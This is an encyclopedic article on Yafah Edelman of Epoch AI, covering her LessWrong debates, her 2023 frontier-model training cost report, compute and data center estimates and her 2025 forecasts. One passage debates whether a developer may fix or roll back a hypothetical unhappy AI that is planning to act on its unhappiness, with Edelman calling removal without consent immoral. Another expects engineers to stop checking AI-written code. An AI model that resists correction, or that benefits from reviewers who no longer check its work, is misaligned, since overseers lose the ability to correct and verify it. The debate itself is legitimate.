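# Yafah Edelman: career and research at Epoch AI

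## Who Yafah Edelman is, and her early writing on LessWrong

Yafah Edelman is the Chief Strategy Officer of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that measures and forecasts progress in artificial intelligence. Her Epoch AI staff page, *Yafah Edelman*, lists her interest as "understanding and measuring the inputs that allow AI to scale." She was previously the institute's Head of Data & Trends, according to *Yafah Edelman*, her profile at MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. Neither profile lists her education or any earlier job.

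### Epoch AI and what it measures

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on hundreds of machine learning models. They thought the field had too much hype and too little measurement, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. In 2022 they published a paper on trends in the computation behind AI models, and its success led them to found Epoch AI as an organization. Jaime Sevilla, one of seven founders, was its director by April 2023. That month, *Excessive AI growth-rate yields little socio-economic benefit* (Nardo, 2023) credited Sevilla with proposing a speed limit for AI.

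Much of what Epoch tracks relates to compute, which means either the computing work that goes into training or running an AI model or the hardware capacity that does it. A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During a training run, the developer's machines set those parameters from data. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference on every request, so only the inference cost grows as a model becomes popular.

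Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Nardo estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Companies train and run most large models on chips called GPUs. One GPU sustaining a hundred trillion operations a second would need nearly 9,000 years to do that much arithmetic, so developers buy or rent GPUs by the thousand.

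Epoch keeps databases of AI hardware, training compute, investment and data centers. It also tests new models, builds benchmarks such as FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), models the effect of AI on the economy, and polls people about how they use AI. A November 2026 estimate by Venkat Somala and Josh You, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, is typical of its hardware research. They estimated that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. Shipments rose about 65% from the previous quarter, but the computing capacity shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

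### First arguments, early 2023

Edelman's early public writing on AI is on LessWrong, an online forum for long essays and comment threads, much of it about AI and the risks it may pose. Many people who work on AI safety read and write there. In 2023 she posted her *Report on Frontier Model Training* there, which covers the cost of training a frontier model, meaning one that competes with the best available when it is released. Her shorter pieces are an essay and a series of comments, which the site collects in *All of YafahEdelman's Comments + Replies*. The collection runs newest first and has no dates, so the timing of some comments is approximate.

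One of Edelman's first posts on AI is about a contest for power between AI systems acting alone and humans with AI advisors. If the two sides were about equally capable, she expected the humans to win, because other people would see them as less dangerous and being trusted helps a great deal in many struggles for power. A commenter agreed and added that even an AI whose goals truly matched human interests would have to overcome prejudice.

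In another early comment, Edelman objected to a post that asked readers with technical knowledge whether they saw major obstacles left on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), but asked them not to name the obstacles. She argued that making such a request without spelling out a strong argument for it creates an unhealthy environment for working out what is true. The counterargument was that naming obstacles would add nothing useful if the person was wrong about them, and would help AI companies get past them if the person was right. Edelman answered that discussion could still do good, saying in deliberately vague terms that the obstacles she had in mind might make misuse of AI an easier problem to work on. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected AGI within about four years, roughly sided with her in practice by asking people to send him their obstacles privately.

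### Gary Marcus's examples

The release of GPT-4 gave her something to test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, had for years published simple prompts that the models got wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, in January 2020 Marcus gave GPT-2 a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, and the model continued it with a total of five trophies. In March 2023, the LessWrong post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 correctly answered 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed.

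A sceptic in the thread objected that Marcus's prompts were famous and almost certainly in GPT-4's training data, perhaps because OpenAI had put them there on purpose. The sceptic said a fair test would rephrase the prompts and change the context a little.

Edelman had done that for a couple of examples, and GPT-4 did just as well. She had also asked the model which prompts Marcus had used, and it did not come up with real ones. Earlier sets of examples had stopped working on newer models, so she argued that anyone who had followed GPT's development should expect these to stop working too, and that "automatic strong skepticism without evidence" was unwarranted. She doubted that OpenAI cared enough about Marcus's criticisms to train against them, though she granted that this would be hard to prove.

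The evidence is thin, since it consists of only a couple of prompts. The recall test is also weaker than it looks, because a model can learn from a text without being able to identify the source. But another commenter gave a better reason to doubt the memorization explanation. The web pages that contained Marcus's prompts also contained GPT-3's wrong answers, so a model that had only memorized those pages would have had no obvious source for the right ones.

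None of this addresses the broader claim, which another participant attributed to Marcus, that whole classes of problems, such as physical and social reasoning, would stay hard for language models regardless of how they did on particular examples. Someone replied that it should then be possible to build a benchmark that models keep failing year after year. That seems right, and such a benchmark would be a much better test of the claim than a list of old prompts.

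### "Against Deep Ideas"

Within a few weeks of that exchange, Edelman published *Against Deep Ideas*, a short essay about AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. She argued that alignment researchers give too much attention to ideas that seem deep.

She proposed that people talk more about research projects that seem deep than about roughly equally promising ones that seem boring. The projects a researcher hears about are therefore a skewed sample, and she concluded that people should start out more sceptical of projects that sound insightful than of those that sound incremental. She thought the effect was fairly strong in alignment because so many people in the field love an intellectual challenge.

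She also answered the objection that the problem may need a profound idea. Even then, she wrote, any particular profound idea will very probably fail, and a problem's importance doesn't make a given solution more likely to work. She argued that researchers should therefore try many directions rather than concentrate on a few.

Two research programs worried her in particular. Natural Abstractions is the hypothesis that very different learning systems tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. Heuristic Arguments is an attempt to formalize arguments about a system that are persuasive but fall short of proof. Both had received a lot of thought "without yielding legible successes as of yet", and neither seemed to her to have a feedback loop that relied on outside checks of progress. She wanted people to notice when an idea felt deep and to ask whether its expected impact was really what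 excited them, though she did not want them to abandon such work.

One commenter found the argument baffling and didn't see why this should be called a bias. Ideas usually seem deep, the commenter argued, because they touch on important and general things, which one would expect to matter for alignment. The commenter advised questioning a deep-seeming project hard, keeping whatever was really deep in it, and throwing out the rest.

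Edelman replied that her example held everything fixed except the feeling of depth. She said some preference for the deep idea might be reasonable for people who trust their intuition, but she thought intuition had a poor record here, since many ideas in philosophy and psychoanalysis had sounded deep and come to nothing. She also thought deep ideas were hard to get rid of, because often the only evidence against one is that nothing concrete has come of it so far. She admitted that she had no empirical analysis to support this, and feared that attempting one would lead to an argument about what counts as success.

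The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that if depth and importance are strongly correlated in practice, then favoring ideas that seem deep is just following the evidence. At most, the commenter wrote, people should expect the deepest-seeming idea to disappoint somewhat, as top-ranked options tend to, and should respond by pursuing several ideas. The commenter also guessed that plenty of productive work had begun with someone thinking about an idea that struck them as deep.

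Her selection argument partly survives this objection, since a boring idea has to spread on its merits, while a deep one may spread because it is appealing. But neither side had measured this effect or the link between depth and importance, so it is unclear which is larger. When readers asked what she would rather see people work on, her examples included earlier theoretical work on machine learning and cryptographers' research on obfuscation (ways of hiding how a program works), which she thought relevant to interpreting neural networks. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel replied that these sounded pretty deep too, and suspected that her real objection was to the particular flavor of idea popular on LessWrong. His criticism is fair, although her complaint about missing feedback loops does not depend on an idea's flavor.

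Soon afterwards, Edelman was similarly skeptical about "petertodd", an odd string of characters that made GPT models produce strange text. Some users read meanings into this text, but her default assumption was that the string had hardly appeared in the training data and the model was producing more or less random garbage.

### The offer to bet on monthly AI use

In April 2023 Nardo argued on LessWrong that AI was advancing faster than the economy could absorb, since prices, contracts and careers take years to adjust. Nardo estimated that the economy would need five to ten years to adapt to ChatGPT's first model, GPT-3.5, and concluded that OpenAI could have held GPT-4 back until 2028–2033 without reducing the benefit to society. Nardo proposed a speed limit, credited to Sevilla, under which the compute of the largest training runs would grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year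 (about 58%, or a doubling every 18 months).

Edelman disputed the second step, the claim that progress beyond the economy's limit brings no benefit. She thought it was either weaker than the argument needed or plainly wrong. She imagined OpenAI releasing a much more general GPT-5 the next day. Programmers would describe a feature and the AI would write it, she would have the AI explain papers to her instead of searching Google, and people would read books written for their niche tastes. She thought these changes would transform daily life within a month, and she called the opposite conclusion a case of clever theory obscuring an obvious reality.

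A commenter answered that it would change *her* life within a month. People who post on LessWrong are very different from the average American, who had only a vague idea of what ChatGPT was for. Even a nearly flawless GPT-5 would take years, possibly decades, to change that person's life noticeably.

Edelman offered to bet that within a year, a majority of Americans would be using a language model at least as capable as GPT-3.5, "directly or indirectly", at least once a month.

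The commenter asked whether those three words would cover Google building its chatbot, Bard, into its search engine. If so, the commenter agreed with her forecast and saw nothing to bet on, since a somewhat better search engine would hardly change anyone's life drastically. Nardo also found the wording vague and suggested opening a question on Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events. Edelman could not find an existing question there, so she invited the commenter to write one and judge the outcome, and said she would trust that judgment.

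The offer was generous, but it did not fix the bet's terms. The disagreement had started over how quickly AI would change ordinary lives, while the bet was about how many people would use it. Both sides could be right, since most of the country might use a language model every month through a search box and barely notice. Edelman later helped run Epoch's polls of how Americans use AI, which require deciding what counts as use before asking any questions.

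### An unhappy AI, and a human baseline

A 2024 exchange considered how a developer could respond if it discovered that its model was unhappy and was making plans to do something about it. A commenter thought it would be simple enough in practice to go back to an earlier version without that property, or to train a smaller model that kept the useful skills but lacked the capacity to be unhappy.

Edelman thought it immoral to remove "someone's ability to be unhappy", or their ability to plan a way out of unhappiness, without their consent. Rolling an AI back to an earlier version seemed more acceptable to her than some alternatives. She feared a botched fix that would leave an AI still suffering but no longer able to act on it. A company that deployed such a system widely would cause suffering on a very large scale.

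In several replies, the commenter argued that current models have no continuous existence, that developers can clear their memory whenever they like, and that the way to avoid the moral problem is never to build in the features that give a model moral weight. The commenter added that human brains also learn without consenting to it. Edelman pointed out that she had taken the unhappy model as a premise and had made no claim about how likely one was, but she thought it hasty to rule one out confidently on theoretical grounds. She also offered a rough calculation about continuity. A person can speak about 100,000 words a day, so if inner monologue runs ten times faster, a day of thought comes to about a million words. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million tokens at once (a token is a word or a piece of one), so something like a day's experience already fitted into a model's working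 memory. This estimate doesn't show whether a model has any experience. When the commenter conceded that the fix sounded bad but called it practical, Edelman answered that it might actually *be* bad, and that it would then be concerning that it was practical.

In a comment on the ARC puzzles, from later in 2024 or the very start of 2025, she returned to the subject of what models cannot do. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of small colored-grid puzzles that tests whether a solver can generalize to something new, according to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*. People often cited it as evidence of language models' limits. For example, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (eggsyntax, 2024) listed novel visual puzzles among the tasks on which research had found that language models fail badly. After results from OpenAI's o1-preview, eggsyntax added that readers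 should move significantly toward thinking such models are capable of general reasoning.

Edelman was replying to someone who had called the puzzles reasonably easy for smart humans. She wrote that there was no strong evidence for this. There was no human baseline, only a report that two people the designers had asked to try the puzzles had solved them all. The best AI score on the leaderboard might already have been close to the human median.

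Commenters showed that she had overstated this, pointing to an average success rate of 84% among paid online workers. Edelman accepted the correction and edited her comment to add that the baseline came from a different and, as far as she knew, easier set of puzzles than the leaderboard used. One of the commenters agreed that the leaderboard puzzles were often considerably harder. Her narrower point still stood, since nobody in the exchange could say how an ordinary person would do on the puzzles used to judge the machines.

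ARC came up again in 2025, in a discussion of how OpenAI had obtained a published score for its o3-mini model. Edelman first thought the company had used extra inference, citing the larger o3's run on ARC. From a graph by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, she estimated that OpenAI had spent more than $300,000 to answer 100 questions, or over $3,000 for each small grid.

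## The 2023 report on what it costs to train a frontier model

Edelman published *Report on Frontier Model Training* on 30 August 2023, as a LessWrong post linking to a Google document. She compiled it from shorter documents as a collection of resources for people who forecast AI, regulate it or work on its safety. For example, regulators were restricting exports of powerful GPUs, and she thought companies could find easy ways around the rules if regulators didn't know how developers use such chips. The people she thanked for advice include James Bradbury of Google DeepMind, Horace He, who worked on Meta's PyTorch software, Lukas Finnveden of Open Philanthropy, and Epoch's Jaime Sevilla.

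A LessWrong moderator hesitated before making the report a curated post, which the site promotes to more readers. The moderator wrote that much of the report was knowledge about how to make more dangerous AI, but that almost everyone likely to do harm with it probably had it already. The moderator thought governments might be an exception, and that better-informed governments could regulate more sensibly or could pour money into an arms race. Edelman had similarly written in her introduction that the major labs probably knew many of these things and that others could work them out for much less than the cost of a serious attempt at a large model.

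### Half a billion dollars for GPT-4

The report defines the cost of a frontier model as the money a company has to spend to create one:

Cost = hardware cost + operating expenditures during creation

Hardware cost is the full price of buying the machines for the training run. Operating expenditures are expenses such as energy, salaries and maintenance while designing and training the model, a period she put at no more than about a year.

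Most analysts counted much less. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), for instance, covers only the compute for the final training run. Counted that way, GPT-4 would have cost about $60 million in hardware rental. But a customer gets that rental rate only by committing for years, often for most of the hardware's useful life, which Edelman thought was closer to a mortgage than to a rental.

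She preferred to start from what companies were known to be spending and raising. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had spent over $400 million on computing and data in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4. Anthropic had reportedly told investors that its next model would cost $1 billion to train, and the startup Inflection AI had raised about $1.5 billion. She estimated from these figures that GPT-4 had cost about half a billion dollars and that the next frontier models would cost around a billion.

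She then checked the estimate from the bottom up. The research firm SemiAnalysis had reported that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs, and she assumed each cost about $15,000, which makes $375 million for the GPUs. If GPUs are 70% of the hardware cost, the total is $536 million, or roughly $500 million.

The 70% is itself an estimate. SemiAnalysis had broken down the price of a server with eight H100s, the A100's successor. Without Nvidia's markup on the whole server, the parts came to about $227,000, of which the GPUs were $195,000. The Next Platform, a trade publication, put the network between servers at about a fifth of a supercomputer's cost, which raises the total to about $284,000 for every eight GPUs and makes the GPUs' share 69%. Edelman thought anything from 50% to 85% was plausible. She expected the share to fall as supercomputers grew, because the number of possible connections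 grows with the square of the number of devices.

She went back to the leak to estimate the split between hardware, staff and power. In it, OpenAI expected to pay $416.45 million for computing and data in 2022, $89.31 million for staff and $38.75 million for unspecified expenses. She dropped the last item, and she ignored the cost of data because the one plausible expense she had found was $200,000. Staff make up 18% of the remaining $506 million. For power, she assumed that the 25,000 GPUs ran all year on electricity at about five cents per kilowatt-hour. At roughly a kilowatt for each GPU and its share of the other equipment, the bill is about $11 million, or 2%. That leaves 80% for hardware.

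These numbers are only roughly consistent. If hardware cost $536 million and was 80% of the total, the total would be about $670 million. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI rented its computing from Microsoft, so the leaked $416 million was probably a year's rent rather than the price of a supercomputer. The leaked figure is some evidence of the size of the sums involved, but it supports the hardware estimate less strongly than the similar figures suggest.

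Another commenter guessed that collecting and curating data could add 20–100% to the total. Edelman answered that even hundreds of thousands of hours of cheap labor would probably cost under a million dollars, and that she knew of no large licensing deals from before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

### Capital cost and amortized cost

The main objection was that a supercomputer does not wear out after one training run. A commenter noticed that Edelman's total was about seven times the cost of the final run. Two or three times seemed believable to the commenter, since developers run many experiments first, but seven times seemed far too high. The commenter thought it reasonable to assume that the developer buys the GPUs outright, but wrote that the estimate should then account for their other uses. If OpenAI bought its A100s for $375 million and used them for six months of testing, three of training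 and nine of inference, only half the price, $188 million, would belong to the training process. The company could also use the chips to train its next model or rent them out.

Edelman replied that this was probably the choice she was least confident in. The right choice depended on what the number was for, and she had in mind questions such as how much capital a lone actor would need and how much a company was betting on AI being profitable. She was tempted to subtract the hardware's expected resale value, but that value was hard to estimate and depended on whether AI turned out to be profitable. If running frontier models proved unprofitable, used GPUs would lose value just when their owner needed to sell them. If it was very profitable, they might sell for more than they had cost, and she thought this could already have happened to OpenAI's A100s.

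A commenter who had managed large cloud computing budgets partly supported her, writing that in practice a company always pays well above the theoretical minimum. It may find a problem and have to repeat part of the training. It cannot sell its GPUs and be sure of buying new ones in time for the next model, and its customers won't start using all of its spare capacity the day after training ends.

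Less than a year later, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues calculated both kinds of cost in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024). They estimated a capital cost of $800 million to acquire the hardware that trained GPT-4, and a cost of $40 million for the final training run, counting energy and the amortized cost of the hardware. They thanked Edelman for conversations about how developers train large models and for feedback on drafts.

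The amortized figure counts the value that the hardware lost during the run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, because newer chips do the same work for less money. Rough arithmetic connects the two figures. Nvidia released the A100 in May 2020, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. If delivery took three months and the final run took another three, the chips were about 21 months old when the run began and had kept 57% of their value, or about $455 million. They then lost 8% of that, or $36 million, during the run, and electricity roughly accounts for the rest of the amortized figure.

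Both figures can be right. A company that wants to know whether GPT-4 paid for itself should count only the hardware value the model used up. A company that wants to build its own GPT-4 has to raise the full cost of the hardware first, and can lose much of it if the model fails. Cottier and colleagues likewise recommended amortized costs for studying the economics of training and using models, and acquisition costs for studying barriers to entry and financial risk. Edelman's questions were mostly about barriers and risk, so her definition suits them, although "GPT-4 cost half a billion dollars" is easy to misread as an amortized cost. If OpenAI was renting the hardware, much of the capital at risk was Microsoft's.

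Their estimate of $800 million is higher than her $500 million mainly because they allowed more for hardware other than the chips. For the A100, they multiplied the chip price by 1.66 to cover the server and by 1.23 to cover the network. With 25,000 chips at $15,000 each, that gives about $770 million. GPUs are then only half of the hardware cost, which is the bottom of Edelman's range. They considered such estimates accurate to within a factor of two, so the two results are compatible.

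They put the amortized hardware cost of developing GPT-4, including experiments, at $90 million. This is about half the figure in the commenter's example, partly because the example wrote off the chips completely after 18 months. Staff made up 29–49% of total development costs across four models, including GPT-4, far above Edelman's 18%. Much of that difference also comes from how hardware costs are counted, since salaries are small beside the full price of a supercomputer. Their figure also includes equity, without which the staff share is 19–33%.

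Cottier and colleagues found that amortized training costs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and projected that the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch still refers readers of its 2023 estimates to their work for the latest research. More recent figures tend to cover whole companies. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. That is far more than any estimate for a single training run, but it covers more than training one model, so it can't be used to test the projection. In 2026, Edelman also produced a breakdown of what AI companies spend.

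### Why the chips cost so much

GPUs were the largest expense in the report, and Edelman argued that people misunderstood what buyers were paying for. She compared Nvidia's two leading AI chips with the RTX 4090, its best gaming GPU.

| | A100 | H100 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $15,000 | $24,000 | $1,599 |
| Processing speed (trillion operations per second) | 624 | 1,979 | 661 |
| Price per trillion operations per second | $24.04 | $12.13 | $2.42 |
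| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 24 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 2.04 | 3.35 | 1.08 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (GB per second) | 600 | 900 | 64 |

The RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, is slightly faster than the A100 at about a tenth of the price. (The A100's speed assumes that developers can train with 8-bit whole numbers, and it is half as fast if they can't.) The AI chips have far more memory, memory bandwidth (how fast a chip reads and writes its own memory) and, above all, interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips). An A100 costs 9.4 times as much as an RTX 4090 and has 9.4 times the interconnect bandwidth. For the H100, the ratios are 15 and 14. Three chips are too few to prove much, but processing speed clearly does not explain the prices.

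Communication between GPUs matters because thousands of them have to work on one model. Edelman described two ways of dividing the work. In the first, each chip handles a few layers of the model and passes its results on, like workers on an assembly line. This raises total output but does little to speed up any single item. In the second, many chips work on the same step together and combine their results. This processes each item faster, but every added chip makes coordination harder. Training at the largest scale needs both methods, and the connections between chips eventually limit each of them.

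A commenter thought the price gap was mostly price discrimination, meaning Nvidia charges AI companies more because they will pay more. Nvidia's software license forbids using the 4090 in data centers, which helps keep the two markets apart. Edelman agreed that the markup on AI chips was probably very high. But she doubted that a license would stop someone spending hundreds of millions of dollars, and noted that Google's competing chip, the TPU v4, cost about as much per hour as the A100. She also calculated that if 80% of the H100's price and 40% of the 4090's is margin, the H100 still costs about five times as much to make, for three times the processing speed.

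Per unit of processing speed, the H100 costs five times as much as the 4090 at market prices, and about 1.7 times as much after her correction for markup. By her own guesses, markup explains most of the gap between those two chips. She replied that what people actually pay is the least speculative measure of cost. That is fair for a report on costs, but it doesn't show that the chips are expensive to produce because of memory and communication.

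The same comparison was one reason she distrusted FLOP as a measure of AI hardware. The other was that FLOP vary in precision. Computers traditionally used 32 bits for each number, while AI chips can train with 16 or even 8, which is much faster. She wrote that such optimizations made a 30-fold difference on the best hardware. A commenter pointed out that this compared the H100's ordinary circuits with its specialized ones, and that on the specialized circuits alone, using fewer bits gave only a fourfold gain. Edelman accepted the correction. The correction hardly weakens her argument, since a single chip's speed still varies 30-fold depending on which operations one counts.

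To show that a FLOP count alone is an incomplete measure of what training requires, Edelman calculated that 250,000 PlayStation 5 consoles, under 1% of those sold, could do the arithmetic used to train GPT-4 in three months. They couldn't actually train it, because they couldn't exchange data fast enough. She estimated that the GPUs that trained GPT-4 sent each other about 19 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), more than five times a forecast of all consumer internet traffic in 2022. Her estimate is very rough because she assumed that the chips used half their available bandwidth throughout training.

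US export rules partly addressed the problem by weighting operations by the length of the numbers. Companies trying to get around the rules had focused on a separate limit on communication, which fits her view of what matters. She suggested energy use, transistor-hours or single-bit logical operations as alternatives to FLOP, but none fully satisfied her.

### Data, and heat seen from space

Edelman thought developers probably would not run out of text to train on, though some researchers expected them to. Most of the experts she consulted did not expect data to become a major bottleneck. Developers could add images and other media, train on the same text several times, or have models learn from games and from correcting their own mistakes. They could also use the large amount of private data, though this would be controversial. She was not certain that any of these options would let models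 improve as quickly as before, but she thought some might work better than ordinary text once models were capable enough.

She was more worried about energy. It was a tiny part of the cost in 2023, and AI supercomputers drew perhaps tens of megawatts, much like ordinary data centers. But some experts thought single supercomputers could need gigawatts within five years if companies spent around $100 billion on each. Cottier and colleagues later extended the trend in power use and similarly projected that the largest training run would need one gigawatt in 2028.

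Edelman proposed that governments could use satellites with infrared cameras to watch for large training runs anywhere in the world. The chips in such a run exchange so much data that they have to sit close together, and they stay busy day and night for months. Their heat comes from one small place and hardly varies, so existing satellites could probably detect it. Aluminum smelters use similar amounts of energy, but they can be told apart because they take in and ship out large amounts of material. Bitcoin miners differ because they often run only when power is cheap.

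Edelman's evidence was a single satellite picture in which a data center showed up as a bright spot. She could not tell how much of the brightness came from heat and how much from a light gray roof. The sharper originals would have cost her $250.

Later work supports the idea of detecting data centers by their heat, but not the hope that heat alone would show which ones are used for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates infrared detection of working data centers as highly feasible within a year, largely for the reason Edelman gave, which is that the chips run constantly and keep the temperature in a narrow range. But it considers satellite images unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore sees most value in combining such images with inspections of suspect sites. It also notes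 that training spread over many smaller clusters is increasingly successful, which weakens Edelman's assumption that the chips must all be in one place.

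## Leading Epoch AI's data work, and the 2025 forecasts

Epoch AI has not published the date Edelman joined. Her 2023 report referred to Epoch AI as an outside organization and thanked Sevilla for advice, which suggests she was not yet on the staff. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* includes a plan to hire "an AI Data Lead" during 2025 but names nobody. She was running the data team by September 2025, when Sevilla introduced her as "our new head of data and analysis" on Epoch AI's podcast, Epoch After Hours.

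As Head of Data & Trends, she was responsible for a database of AI models. Epoch AI had added more than 1,200 models to it in 2024, along with over 170 estimates of training compute. Part-time contractors collect much of the data. According to Epoch AI's job advertisement *Data Scientist (Contract)*, they report to Edelman and work 10 to 30 hours a week. They read papers for details of how developers built their models, record benchmark scores, go through satellite images and building permits, and search financial disclosures and news reports for facts about AI companies. They also help write data insights, the institute's short studies built around one chart. In its 2025 impact report, Epoch AI (2026) counted 38 new data insights, up from 14 the year before. Edelman also mentored researchers on compute and hardware in the MATS program.

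### Estimating training compute from outside

Companies often keep the training compute of their best models secret, so outsiders have to work it out. There are two standard ways to do this. One starts from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × training time

The other starts from the model:

Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

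The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The model does about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Grok 3, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in early 2025, illustrates the first method. Edelman said on the podcast that Epoch thought xAI had trained it on about 80,000 GPUs, and that the longer training runs of the time lasted a few months. If the GPUs were H100s, which do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and ran at 40% of that speed for 90 days, the total would be about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly nine times Nardo's figure for GPT-4. A six-month run would double that total.

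In December 2026 Anthropic gave estimators a rare chance to check their work. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The next day on LessWrong, backslashN added in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

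Vladimir Nesov's reply to that post shows how an estimate can go wrong. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models used 650 billion parameters for each token and that Anthropic had trained them on 120 tokens per parameter. That makes 78 trillion tokens, and the second formula gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After Kaplan's article, Nesov lowered the guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7 × 10²⁵, about a quarter as much. The smaller model size accounts for half of the reduction, because assuming a fixed number of tokens per parameter counts any error in the size twice.

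It is unclear whether Kaplan also had Epoch's estimates in mind. The article discusses trends in the ECI, apparently Epoch's index of model capabilities, but that index does not measure compute. Epoch's figures for Anthropic would in any case be less certain than its figure for Grok 3, since Edelman said that Epoch knew more about xAI's computing than about most other companies'. This was also not Anthropic's first correction. In March 2025 Willison (2025) posted a note from a writer who had covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had told the writer that the model was not in the 10²⁶ FLOP class and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger.

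As Nesov pointed out, Kaplan's remark concerns *most* of the year's models, so Anthropic's largest ones may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN saw the remark as bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a developer who needs less compute is easier to miss. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require.

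### Measuring data centers

Epoch AI's largest data project of this period was a public map of the biggest AI data centers. Epoch credits the data and analysis to Ben Cottier, Edelman, Rohan Parekh and others. The project grew out of an earlier database of GPU clusters and uses satellite images and permits to track each site's power, computing capacity and construction schedule. Data centers are much harder to hide than the details of a training run. Edelman had proposed using satellites to find AI data centers in 2023, though her idea then was to detect their heat.

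Analysts first estimate a data center's power capacity, then use it to estimate the number of chips and their cost. Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on and around its buildings roughly indicates how much power it can draw. Permits for generators or electrical equipment provide a second estimate, and pictures taken months apart show which buildings are finished. Analysts then divide the power by what one chip needs, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, to get the number of chips. They multiply that number by a chip's speed to get the computing capacity, and by a chip's price to get the cost.

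Edelman's figures for xAI's site in Memphis show how large the uncertainty can be. She estimated that the site had between 100,000 and 200,000 GPUs when xAI trained Grok 3. If each was an H100 that needed about 1.4 kilowatts in all, the site drew between 140 and 280 megawatts. At the prices in her 2023 report, with GPUs making up 70% of the total, the hardware would have cost between $3.4 billion and $6.9 billion. The twofold uncertainty in the number of chips carries through to the power and cost estimates. The range is wider still for a site where nobody knows which chips are inside, because newer chips do more work with the same power.

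A site's capacity also sets only an upper limit on the training runs there. According to Edelman's figures, xAI used 40% to 80% of the Memphis GPUs for Grok 3. Epoch AI still argues that construction gives early, concrete signs of how fast the industry's capacity is growing and where it may run into limits. As of January 2026, Epoch AI needed larger donations to extend its satellite tracking to China and other countries.

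### Slower growth in training runs

The September 2025 podcast with Sevilla was Edelman's longest public forecast. They described what they called a modal world, choosing the next step that seemed most likely at each point and leaving out political intervention. Sevilla warned that colleagues at Epoch might disagree.

Sevilla noted that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. Edelman expected this growth to slow within two years, and thought it probably already had. Part of the growth had come from longer runs, and she did not think developers would let them get much longer. Chips and methods keep improving, so a company that starts later can finish sooner. Companies also have a lot of work to do on a model after the main training run, and do not want to wait six months to start that work. She estimated that without longer runs, compute would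 grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year.

Sevilla objected that companies were building giant clusters specifically to train giant models. Edelman answered that xAI had used only part of its cluster for Grok 3, and that Grok 4 was essentially Grok 3 with additional training that took less compute than the original run. This brought Sevilla closer to her view. Edelman agreed that companies could keep up the fivefold pace for a couple of years by using whole clusters, but she didn't expect them to.

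Changes in run length alone do not explain her numbers, in which growth falls from 5 to 3. Sevilla remembered run lengths growing by about 30% a year, and an end to that increase would lower growth only to about 3.8. Edelman thought run lengths had grown somewhat faster, but the rate would have to be at least 67% a year to explain a fall to 3. Slow construction of data centers, which she also mentioned, may explain the rest.

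Even so, they agreed that the largest run would reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which Sevilla called a thousand times the compute of current runs. This forecast is compatible with a slowdown if Grok 3 is the starting point, because going from 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025 to 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 takes growth of about 2.8 times a year.

### Who will write and check the code

With that much compute, Edelman expected agents that could do simple computer tasks cheaply and reliably. She would not be surprised if people had stopped writing code by the end of the decade. She already had ChatGPT write nearly all the code for her data analysis. Sevilla accepted that AI might write most code by then, but saw a large gap between writing code and doing the rest of an engineer's job.

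They differed more about whether people would still check the code. Sevilla thought companies would be nervous about software that only an AI understood, and would have engineers review it. Edelman thought reviewing would come to feel pointless. An engineer would report a mistake, look into it, and find that the AI had been right. After this had happened enough times, the engineer would approve everything without really reading it, and customers would buy from whichever company charged less. She expected engineers to keep their jobs for a while because so much of their work is other tasks, such as deciding what to build, testing it and talking to other teams.

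This argument depends on the AI's code always being better than the reviewer's. If it is only usually better, a reviewer who has stopped reading the code will miss the rare serious errors that Sevilla's companies would be paying to prevent.

She expected people to start using new AI abilities within a year or two, and possibly within months. ChatGPT was already on people's phones, so a new feature would reach them without their installing anything. OpenAI could even have the model look through each user's past activity and suggest tasks it had since learned to do. Her 2023 bet on monthly AI use had rested on a similar view of how fast people adopt AI.

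### The Riemann hypothesis

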